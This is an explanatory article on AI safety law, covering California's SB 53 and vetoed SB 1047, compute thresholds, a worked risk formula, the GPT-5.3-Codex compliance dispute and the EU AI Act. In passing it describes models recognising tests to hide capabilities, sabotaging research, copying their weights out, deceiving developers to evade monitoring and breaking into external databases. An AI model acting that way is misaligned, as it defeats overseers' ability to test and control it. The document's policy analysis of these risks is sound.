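# Legally required safety processes for AI development: what they look like, and what they can and cannot prevent

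## What it means to require a safety process by law

A legally required safety process is a series of steps that the law requires a company to carry out, and usually to document, because its product could do serious harm. Drug makers in the United States must send regulators their trial protocols and results before and during testing, and government inspectors work on site at nuclear plants. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) contrasts these industries with artificial intelligence, where developers have had to disclose little before releasing a product.

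A few governments have written such duties for AI into law. The laws apply to *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and address large-scale harms such as help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and systems that escape the control of the people running them. Broadly, the developer must find out whether a model has dangerous abilities, decide what safeguards it needs, and record the result. How much this achieves depends heavily on when in development the duty applies and whether the developer's tests can detect dangerous abilities.

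### How a frontier model is made, and where a gate can stand

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean an immense set of examples, much of it from the internet. In *pre-training*, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, processing these examples and adjusting the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In *post-training*, developers prepare the model for use, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and alternate between this and testing until the model meets their specification. They then connect it to other software, such as a chat window, a filter for harmful requests, or tools that let it browse the web and run code. The fifth stage,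 deployment, includes both *internal use* by the company's own staff and release to customers or the public. After release, the developer monitors and updates the system.

A *gate* is a point in this sequence that a developer may not pass until it has met a stated requirement. The earliest possible gate is before training. The developer already knows roughly how much computation it plans to use, so a law can single it out then. Under California's SB 53, a 2025 state law whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts a training run of the stated size. Because the model does not exist yet and cannot be tested, a gate at this point can only require plans and security measures.

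A law can also require developers to pass safety tests before they continue training a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends evaluating frontier models during training as well as after it, so that developers spot threats sooner. In practice, a developer would save a copy of the model at intervals, test each copy, and stop training if a result crossed a threshold the developer had set in advance.

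The next stage is the start of internal use, followed by public release, where most existing duties apply. Kwon and Casper trace this to ordinary product law, which assumes that development ends before deployment begins, that risk comes from outside users, and that obligations start when a product enters the market. None of these assumptions fits frontier AI well. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that OpenAI staff used GPT-4 for roughly six months before its public launch. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used an early version of its Mythos Preview model internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. It then gave the model to a small set of cybersecurity partners and said it had no plans for general release, because the model could find and exploit unknown software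 flaws on its own. A safety requirement that applies only at general release might never cover such a model.

Internal use can also be the riskier stage. Delaney and colleagues point out that internal models often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and the company's own code, and that staff may work with "helpful-only" variants, which lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Outsiders see little of this. SB 53's definition of "deploy" also excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation, so a contractor can test a model before the company has met the law's requirements for release.

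A last difficulty is that the stages are becoming harder to tell apart. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that the behaviour in operation of *agents*, AI systems that plan and take many steps on their own, is hard to predict from pre-deployment testing alone. Kwon and Casper add that a company can keep retraining an internal system and connecting it to other systems, with no new version to mark the change. A gate needs a point at which someone stops and checks, and continuous development may not have one.

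### Which models a law covers

Most lawmakers use a *training compute threshold* to define which models fall under these duties. The law applies to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing a thousand trillion useful operations a second, would take a little under twelve days to reach it. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25, a tenth as much, but only presumes that models above that number are covered. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models and compares the laws on them, the EU's AI Office can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it.

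The threshold is based on computation because using more of it in training has tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more damage. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls the threshold a simple and clean but imprecise solution. Its advantages are mostly practical, since a developer can estimate the figure before training but cannot know a model's abilities until it has the model. SB 53 requires a state department to review the definition every year and to consider whether developers can work out in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it.

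The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that in April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and 2 with more than 10^26. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 were 165 models above 10^25 (range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (range 45 to 148). A regulator staffed for a handful of assessments would then have dozens to do.

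A more serious problem is that developers can now also increase a model's capability by using more computation when it runs, either by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers and keeping the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model that took 10^24 operations to train and might, with 10,000 times more computation at the time of use, perform like one that took 10^27. The first model's training computation would still be well below both thresholds. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing instruments and found that none attaches any duty to computation at the time of use. SB 53 closes one gap by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. The alternative is to define the frontier by capability, without a numerical threshold, as the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026)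 does, but then somebody has to evaluate a model to learn whether the duty to evaluate it applies.

### A process, a result, or liability after harm

Once a model falls under the law, the law can ask for quite different things.

A law can require the developer to **follow a process**. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) describes this as management-based regulation: the firm must evaluate the risks its business creates and develop its own plan for managing them. SB 53 is the clearest AI example. A large developer must write a *safety framework* (its own rules for measuring dangerous capabilities and for the safeguards each level requires), publish it, and comply with it. The regulator does not need to know the right test for a dangerous model, which helps because nobody is sure what that test is. The drawback is that the company largely sets its own standard. Delaney and colleagues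 observe that the California and New York laws set no minimum for what the plan must contain. A process rule can be much more detailed, as the European one is.

A law can require a particular test result. Performance-based regulation of this kind specifies the outcome and leaves the method to the firm. For frontier AI, this is still mainly a proposal. Under the "release gate" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, regulators could in time decide whether to authorise deployment on the basis of independent tests. If the tests did not show that a model was acceptably safe, the regulator could require more tests, more safeguards or further training. Such a rule is stronger than a process rule, because a developer that followed every required step and still got a bad result could not release the model. But it needs a measurement that people trust, and the *International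 AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict a system's real-world usefulness or risk.

The law can instead stay out of development and impose **liability after harm**. If a model helped an attacker shut down a hospital network, the hospital could sue, and a court would ask whether the developer had taken reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that frontier developers should have wider duties of care because general-purpose models can pose threats through their underlying capabilities, whatever their intended use. Liability gives developers a reason to take precautions that no regulator thought of. But it works badly for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has and no payment undoes mass deaths. The threat of a lawsuit can also prevent harm only if the developer takes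 it seriously.

Real proposals mix process requirements with other kinds. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) lists requirements that developers could face, including a duty to assess risk (a process), a duty to keep risk below certain thresholds (a result) and a duty to accept outside scrutiny. Actual legislation leans towards process. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus across American states and other countries on making developers implement and publish safety frameworks. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the more market-minded think tank AEI, defends that choice, arguing that mandated transparency is the right start because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. That is a fair argument for beginning with process rules, but it gives no reason to think that the processes find the dangers.

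### Non-compliance risk and failure risk

A required process can leave the public exposed in two ways. *Non-compliance risk* is the risk that a developer does not carry out the process, or does so only on paper. For example, a company might skip its biological weapons tests to meet a launch date. *Failure risk* is the risk that the developer carries out the process as required and the system still causes harm, for example because the model has an ability that the tests were not designed to detect.

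Other writers make similar distinctions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) separates problems caused by a lack of scientific or technical consensus from shortcomings in implementation where consensus exists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 1* sorts past failures in other sectors into three classes by where they arose: leaders who never committed to compliance, internal procedures that did not match company policy, and employees who ignored an established process or automated systems that did not perform as intended. The third class includes both non-compliance by employees and malfunctions that can occur even at a company that did everything the law asked.

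Penalties enforce a safety process by influencing what developers choose to do. Suppose skipping an assessment is worth G to a developer, the authorities discover the omission with probability d, and the fine is F. A developer that cares only about money will comply when d × F is greater than G. Lawmakers can raise F, and they can raise d by sending in auditors or protecting whistleblowers. Both numbers may be low at present. METR gives the maximum civil penalty under SB 53 as $1 million per violation. The heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, for whom $1 million is less than a day's revenue. Fines for several violations can add up, though, and exposure would harm a company beyond the fine itself. As for detection, the World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found most of them weaker on verification and compliance than on institutions and organisation.

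A fine can make a company run a safety test, but it cannot make the test detect a danger that it is not good enough to detect. SB 53's rule against false statements about catastrophic risk reflects this limit by exempting statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer whose honest, careful assessment turns out to be wrong therefore does not break that rule, and it is hard to see how the law could penalise such a mistake without punishing people for the limits of the science. Penalties do have some indirect effect on the risk that tests miss a danger. A law can fine a company for giving its testers too little time or access, and a company that fears lawsuits may pay for better research. But penalties mainly affect whether companies do the safety work at all.

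### A worked example

A small formula shows how the two risks combine. The example is this reference's own, and its numbers are invented, not estimates for any real developer.

Let *p* be the chance that a release is dangerous. A required assessment stops a dangerous release only if three things all happen: the developer really does the assessment (chance *c*), the assessment finds the danger (chance *s*), and the developer acts on the finding (chance *a*). The chance of all three is *c·s·a*, so the risk that remains is

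*p*(1 − *c·s·a*).

Non-compliance risk mainly affects *c*, and failure risk mainly affects *s*. The factor *a* can reflect either risk, depending on whether the law requires the developer to act. We assume *p* = 10% throughout.

| Case | *c* | *s* | *a* | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 7.3% |
| Stricter enforcement only | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 5.7% |
| Better tests only | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.1% |
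| Both | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.3% |

At the starting point, the law cuts the risk by only about a quarter, although each factor looks respectable on its own. Stricter enforcement alone lowers the risk by 1.6 percentage points, and better tests alone lower it by 2.2. Together they lower it by 5.0, more than the sum of the two, because better tests reduce risk more when more people run them. Enforcement alone cannot bring the risk below 5.5%, however large the fines, because that much remains even with perfect compliance (*c* = 1) if the tests are still mediocre.

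The evaluation gap is one reason to worry about *s* in particular. Another is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to distinguish test settings from real deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this has become more common and could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. Evaluation awareness makes *s* smaller than a test's designers believe.

The 0.9 for *a* may also be too high, because someone inside the company has to be able to stop a launch that a lot of money depends on. In its recommendations to one company it graded, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) said it was unclear which internal body could halt deployment independently of the executives. If *a* falls to 0.5 in the last row of the table, the remaining risk rises from 2.3% back to 5.7%.

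The formula so far covers only harm after release. Let *q* be the chance of harm before the gate, during training or internal use. The total is then *q* + (1 − *q*)·*p*(1 − *c·s·a*). With *q* = 2%, the starting point becomes 9.2% and the best row 4.3%, nearly half of which comes from before the gate. The 2% remains even when *c*, *s* and *a* all equal 1. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a post from METR, argues that tests before release do nothing about a model that misbehaves during training or internal use, where it might sabotage research or copy its weights to outside machines. Moving the gate to the start of internal use would let the assessment address some of this risk. The part that arises in training would need checks during the run and security measures that do not depend on any test.

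The formula's weakest assumption is that the factors are independent, so that a law can raise *c* without changing the others. A mandate may make careful assessments routine, with people who once tested because they were worried now testing to complete required paperwork and choosing the tests that are easiest to document. A developer may also look less hard for problems if it must act on what it finds. Suppose a law raises *c* from 0.6 to 0.95 but *s* falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The remaining risk is 7.4%, slightly higher than without the law. With these numbers, the law increases risk whenever it pushes *s* below about 0.32.

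*p* and *c* have a similar problem, because the companies in the greatest hurry may be both the most likely to skip the assessment and the most likely to ship something dangerous. The relevant value of *c* is how often developers do the assessment when the release is in fact dangerous. If *c* is 0.6 on average but 0.4 for dangerous releases, the starting point is 8.2% rather than 7.3%. The formula also treats all harms as the same size and ignores the benefits lost when safe models are held back.

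As of December 2026, California, the European Union and China have binding rules. The EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers over frontier models in August, and China requires a security assessment and filing before public launch. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The United States has no binding federal law of this kind. The accord that the heads of the leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier developers, as still under revision.

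## California: a developer must publish a safety framework and keep to it

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was much stricter than the one now in force. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have placed duties on developers before they trained a model and banned them from releasing a model that was too dangerous. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists the Assembly's vote on 28 August 2024 and the governor's veto on 29 September. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025.

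### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse and build the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training run and every copy of the model that the developer controlled.

Before training, the developer also had to write a safety and security protocol setting out how it would test the model and when it would shut the model down. The protocol's requirements had to be objective and detailed enough for an outsider to tell easily whether the developer had followed them.

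The bill's next requirements applied before a developer used a model for anything other than training and evaluation. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and put safeguards in place. Letting staff use the model for everyday coding would therefore have required the same assessment as a public launch. The bill prohibited both internal use and public launch if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

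From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer every year, and a senior officer would have signed an annual statement of compliance for the state's attorney general. The statement would have had to assess the risk that following the protocol would not prevent critical harm.

Even this bill would not have made developers wait for official permission. Its nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations, such as updates to the computation threshold, but not individual models. Developers would have decided for themselves whether the ban applied, and the attorney general could have sued those who got it wrong. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, or 30% for a repeat violation. At the $100 million minimum, those limits would have been $10 million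 and $30 million. The attorney general could also have asked a court to order a developer to stop.

In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces at length, Newsom objected to the vetoed bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also thought it wrong to apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and appointed a working group of academics. Its June 2025 report emphasised transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation.

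Like SB 1047, SB 53 covers only the largest models, which was Newsom's first criticism of the earlier bill. It reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue and drops most of SB 1047's strict standards.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Security, shutdown ability, written protocol | No separate gate; a large developer needs a published framework |
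| Before internal use | Assessment and safeguards; ban if the risk is unreasonable | Framework must describe how the company reviews risk before extensive use |
| Before release | The same assessment and ban | A public report, which may appear on the day of release |
| Outside check | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
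| Largest fine | 10% of training computation cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

Lawmakers cut SB 53 back further on its way through the legislature. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a version with annual audits of whether developers kept to their own protocols, starting only in 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. By September 2025, according to the committee, lawmakers had removed the audits, lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, and taken away the attorney general's power to adjust the law's scope by regulation. The committee presented the changes as responses to the bill's opponents and called the result "very light-touch".

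### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places basic duties on every frontier developer and heavier ones on a *large frontier developer*, one whose revenue, including its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

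Every large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes "how the large frontier developer approaches" ten topics. Four deal directly with catastrophic risk: the thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk, the safeguards applied in response, the review of both before the company releases the model or uses it extensively internally, and the risks of internal use, including a model evading oversight. The other six are outside assessors, security for unreleased model weights, incident response, internal governance, the use of recognised standards, and the criteria for updating the framework.

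The phrase "how it approaches" leaves nearly everything to the company, but the company must then follow its published framework, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains. A framework that did not mention outside assessors would break the law, but one stating that the company consults them where appropriate probably would not.

Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

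Before or when releasing a new model, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on using it. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took under their framework. Developers can put all this in a system card, the technical document that companies already tend to publish with a new model. They can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe and justify the removals where they can do so safely.

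Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule, and they are confidential and exempt from public records requests. No other routine filing covers models that outsiders have never seen. Because the summaries are periodic, a company could use such a model for months before the state learns of it.

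A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

SB 53's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the same condition applies to loss of control over a model. A company must report a model that deceives it to get round its monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. SB 1047's wider definition included any escape or theft of weights that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53 the state may therefore learn little about near misses, which are an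 important source of warning in aviation.

A large developer can be fined up to $1 million, depending on the severity of the violation, if it does not publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine. Smaller frontier developers also have reporting duties, but the penalty clause does not mention them, so they cannot be fined under that clause for neglecting those duties.

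SB 53 also forbids companies from punishing or silencing employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### No official approves the model

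SB 53 does not require a company to get an official's approval, or to show an official its tests, before training, internal use or release. It has no state board that receives filings 30 days before a launch, and it requires no such filing, though some web pages say otherwise. Only SB 1047 included a board, and SB 53's 30-day period starts when a company changes its framework.

SB 53 therefore differs from a drug law, under which the maker has to wait for a regulator's decision before selling the drug. A developer whose assessment found a catastrophic risk would have to publish a summary of that finding by the day of release, but nothing in the act would forbid the launch unless the developer's own framework did.

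The state has limited means of finding out whether a company is telling the truth. According to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI is an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, but the text of the act supports its claim about verification. The act provides for no inspections or audits. It requires companies to keep unredacted versions of their documents for five years, but does not expressly give the attorney general the right to see them, as SB 1047 would have done. ARI also quotes Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

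### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test of SB 53 came about five weeks after it took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach "High" for cybersecurity under the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The rating meant OpenAI considered the model good enough at coding to facilitate significant cyber harm, especially if its use was automated or at scale.

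Under OpenAI's framework, a model with High cyber risk needs special safeguards against misalignment, meaning measures to stop it from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI broke its own framework, which violates SB 53.

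OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were needed only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. That wording came from the safety report OpenAI published with the model. The company accepted that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had used the report to clarify its meaning.

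The Midas Project read the framework as requiring the safeguards whenever a model has a High cyber rating. OpenAI had announced that rating for GPT-5.3-Codex, so on this reading releasing the model without the safeguards was a breach. OpenAI read the framework as requiring them only if the model also showed long-range autonomy. It said the model had not, based on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

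Even on OpenAI's reading, the facts were open to challenge. The company has said that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and uses proxies while it develops better tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. A court would have to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy without a good way to measure it, relying mostly on evidence from OpenAI's own tests and staff.

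Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Encode co-sponsored SB 53, so he is not neutral, but his complaint that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor changed it before the release identifies the company's difficulty. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework, but OpenAI said it had not needed to.

The statute offers the attorney general three ways to pursue such a case:

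- OpenAI might have failed to comply with its own framework. This is the most direct claim, and the act gives no exemption for good faith here, although the size of the fine depends on severity.
- It might have made a misleading statement about its compliance. The good-faith exemption applies to this claim, and an ambiguous text would help the company.
- It might have changed its framework without saying so. If the "in conjunction with" condition was new, OpenAI had to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

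The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny whether it was investigating. There is no public sign that the office acted on the complaint, though California later sued OpenAI over the attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The Midas Project could not go to court itself, because only the attorney general can seek the fine.

Publication partly worked. Within days of the release, a small outside group compared the framework with the safety report, found an apparent conflict and made the company explain itself in public. But the group could do this only because OpenAI had rated its own model as High. Had the company rated it just below the threshold, outsiders would have had no obvious conflict to find. If disclosures like this lead to fines, a developer also has a reason to be less forthcoming in its next rating.

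### Writing the rule that will be enforced

The problem in the Codex case is likely to recur, because SB 53 lets a developer write the rule that the state will enforce against it. A company could promise in its framework not to release a model that scores above 50% on a certain hacking test until an outside team has failed to break its safeguards. Or it could promise only to consider additional safeguards, as appropriate, for models with significant cyber abilities. Either promise would probably satisfy the statute, but only the first could easily lead to a fine.

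Vague wording lowers the expected fine for skipping an assessment because nobody can prove a breach. Raising the maximum fine does not solve this, and it gives a cautious legal department even more reason to prefer vague wording.

A framework can reasonably leave a company some flexibility, because a company locked into an outdated test might waste effort on it or miss a better one. The Legislature lets companies rewrite their frameworks at any time, provided that they publish and justify the change. Lobbyists, reporters and regulators can compare the versions, and an embarrassing justification does the company some harm.

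One weakness is that the act does not require a company to publish a looser rule before relying on it. A company could discover that a finished model crosses one of its thresholds, raise the threshold the next day and release the model the day after. On a plain reading, it would then have up to 30 days to publish the new framework. Its release report would still have to describe its assessments, and any claim that it had kept to the older, published framework could be a false statement.

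SB 1047 would have limited the vagueness by requiring a protocol specific enough for a third party to check. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described SB 53's minimum requirements to Nolan: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it and do not violate it. He was criticizing OpenAI for failing to meet such a low standard, but his description of the law is fair.

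Officials may settle some of the open questions. Curl (2025) argues in the legal publication Lawfare that the practical effect of California's new AI laws depends on how the attorney general and other officials define their key terms, and that they should try to resolve ambiguities early. Ambiguities in a company's own framework are harder to resolve, because no agency can define what OpenAI meant by a sentence in the Preparedness Framework, and each company uses different terms.

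### How outside graders score the frameworks

Researchers at the non-profit SaferAI graded how much twelve companies promise in their published safety frameworks (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

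The researchers scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). Vague promises such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm ones such as "we will". One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the groups and another did it for governance, then two more checked all the scores for consistency. The team published its reasoning for all 780 scores.

Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not doing things that at least one competitor already does.

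All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most reserved discretion over major decisions such as pausing development. Some measured risk relative to their competitors, which would let the whole industry lower its standards together. The researchers concluded that outsiders often could not determine whether a company had kept its commitments. They also noted that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under SB 53.

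These grades have limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They assess only what a company promises in one document, so they can understate or overstate how careful it is in practice. They also record whether a process exists, not whether it would work. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and SaferAI had helped write one of the graded frameworks, that of the Emirati company G42. Rankings also vary with the method. Meta beat Google DeepMind here, 21% to 20%, but another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20% on a broader set of safety practices. A gap of a few points therefore means little, but the finding that promises are vague is based on quoted text that anyone can check.

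The same study found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 omitted them. Grok 4, released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities. xAI had also released Grok 4 without a model card, despite committing in its framework to share evaluation results. A company covered by SB 53 would now risk a fine if it skipped the release report. It could still delete the thresholds, as long as it published the new text and gave a reason.

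Anthropic's 34% was for its Responsible Scaling Policy. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which the SaferAI researchers considered less comprehensive. If the state holds Anthropic only to the compliance framework, the fuller promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy remain voluntary. Two months after publishing the framework, Anthropic rewrote that policy and, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

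### Do self-written rules change anything?

Evidence from another field suggests that a law like SB 53 can do more than make companies write down what they wanted to do anyway. By the late 1990s, fourteen American states had passed laws that made factories plan how to reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals. The factories wrote the plans themselves, and the laws generally did not specify what the plans had to achieve.

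In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), the economist Lori Bennear tested whether these laws worked. She used data on about 31,000 manufacturing plants, which have to report their toxic releases every year, and compared plants in states with planning laws to plants elsewhere, before and after the laws took effect. Because pollution was falling across the country, a before-and-after comparison alone would have overstated the laws' effect.

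Plants under the planning laws cut their releases by roughly 30% relative to the comparison plants. They were also more likely to change their production to create less pollution. The effect lasted for about six years and then faded.

This is a large effect for a law that let companies set their own goals. The usual explanation is that planning makes managers look at something they had neglected, and some of what they find is cheap to fix, as when a factory saves money on solvent by wasting less of it. That would also explain why the effect faded, since a plant can fix the cheap problems only once.

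SB 53 is stronger than the pollution laws in one respect, because a company must comply with its own framework, whereas those laws generally did not punish a plant for missing its own targets. AI developers also seem to have easy improvements left to make, judging by the SaferAI scores. The gap between the median company and the best available practice was largest in governance, where the scores were 20% and 75%. Companies scored badly on measures such as having an executive responsible for risk or an internal audit of risk controls, which they could copy from each other without any new science. An annual review and public comparison might well push them to do so.

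The analogy is weaker for the dangers that matter most. Bennear could measure pounds of chemicals every year in thousands of plants, and so could the plants' managers. There is no yearly count of narrowly avoided catastrophes, and there are only a handful of large frontier developers to compare. Careful testing can also delay a profitable launch, so complying with the law often costs the company money. Planning can't supply a reliable test for long-range autonomy if nobody has invented one. The best available practice for analysing risk scored only 39%, which suggests developers have much less to copy here.

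It is too early for a similar study of SB 53, which had been in force for only eleven months by December 2026. The first official evidence is due from 1 January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both summaries will be anonymous and aggregated, so they may show how often companies report problems, but not which companies.

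### Putting the law into practice

The most substantial advice to California on implementing SB 53 is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November 2026 by thirteen writers led by Scott Singer. It defends the law's basic design, arguing that acting too early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and must disclose information about them. The report considers this modest first law a reasonable way to gather evidence about what a stricter one should contain.

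The report identifies three early choices that will shape the law for years: which companies it covers, how detailed frameworks must be, and how officials sort incoming information about incidents. It recommends that California improve its ability to evaluate models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research, which could greatly speed up progress.

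The statute makes some of this advice hard to follow. Only the Legislature can adopt the changes that the Department of Technology proposes in its yearly review of the law's definitions. No agency has clear authority under the act to demand a more detailed framework. The statute also defines "incident", so a company whose model broke into an outside database without hurting anyone might not have to report it. Ziosi lists unauthorised access to external databases among the risks that have moved from hypothetical to documented since the law passed. The Office of Emergency Services can invite voluntary reports and look for patterns in the internal-use summaries, but stronger verification would need new legislation or a willing attorney general.

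Some people who worked on the report have a stake in the outcome. One writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has since joined OpenAI. This gives them practical knowledge, but it may also make them more comfortable than an outside critic like ARI with a system that relies on companies' cooperation.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's law in requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and keep to it, but it gives them 72 hours to report an incident, where California allows 15 days. The act creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Illinois law adds independent audits.

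## The European Union: a prescribed sequence of risk assessment

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, and the code that goes with it prescribe far more of the safety process than SB 53, which leaves the design to the company. Article 55 of the Act covers providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its term for frontier models. Systemic risk means, roughly, large-scale harm that stems from the abilities of the most advanced models. Providers must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and secure the model and the computers that hold it against attack.

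Article 55 does not explain how to do any of this. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out the steps. Independent experts wrote it under Article 56, which provides for such a code. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the duties in Article 55 bind them either way.

To illustrate the sequence, suppose that Aldine, an imaginary company that has signed the Code, plans to train a model named Heron with 4 × 10^25 operations and release it in Europe on 1 September 2027.

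### Notification and the framework

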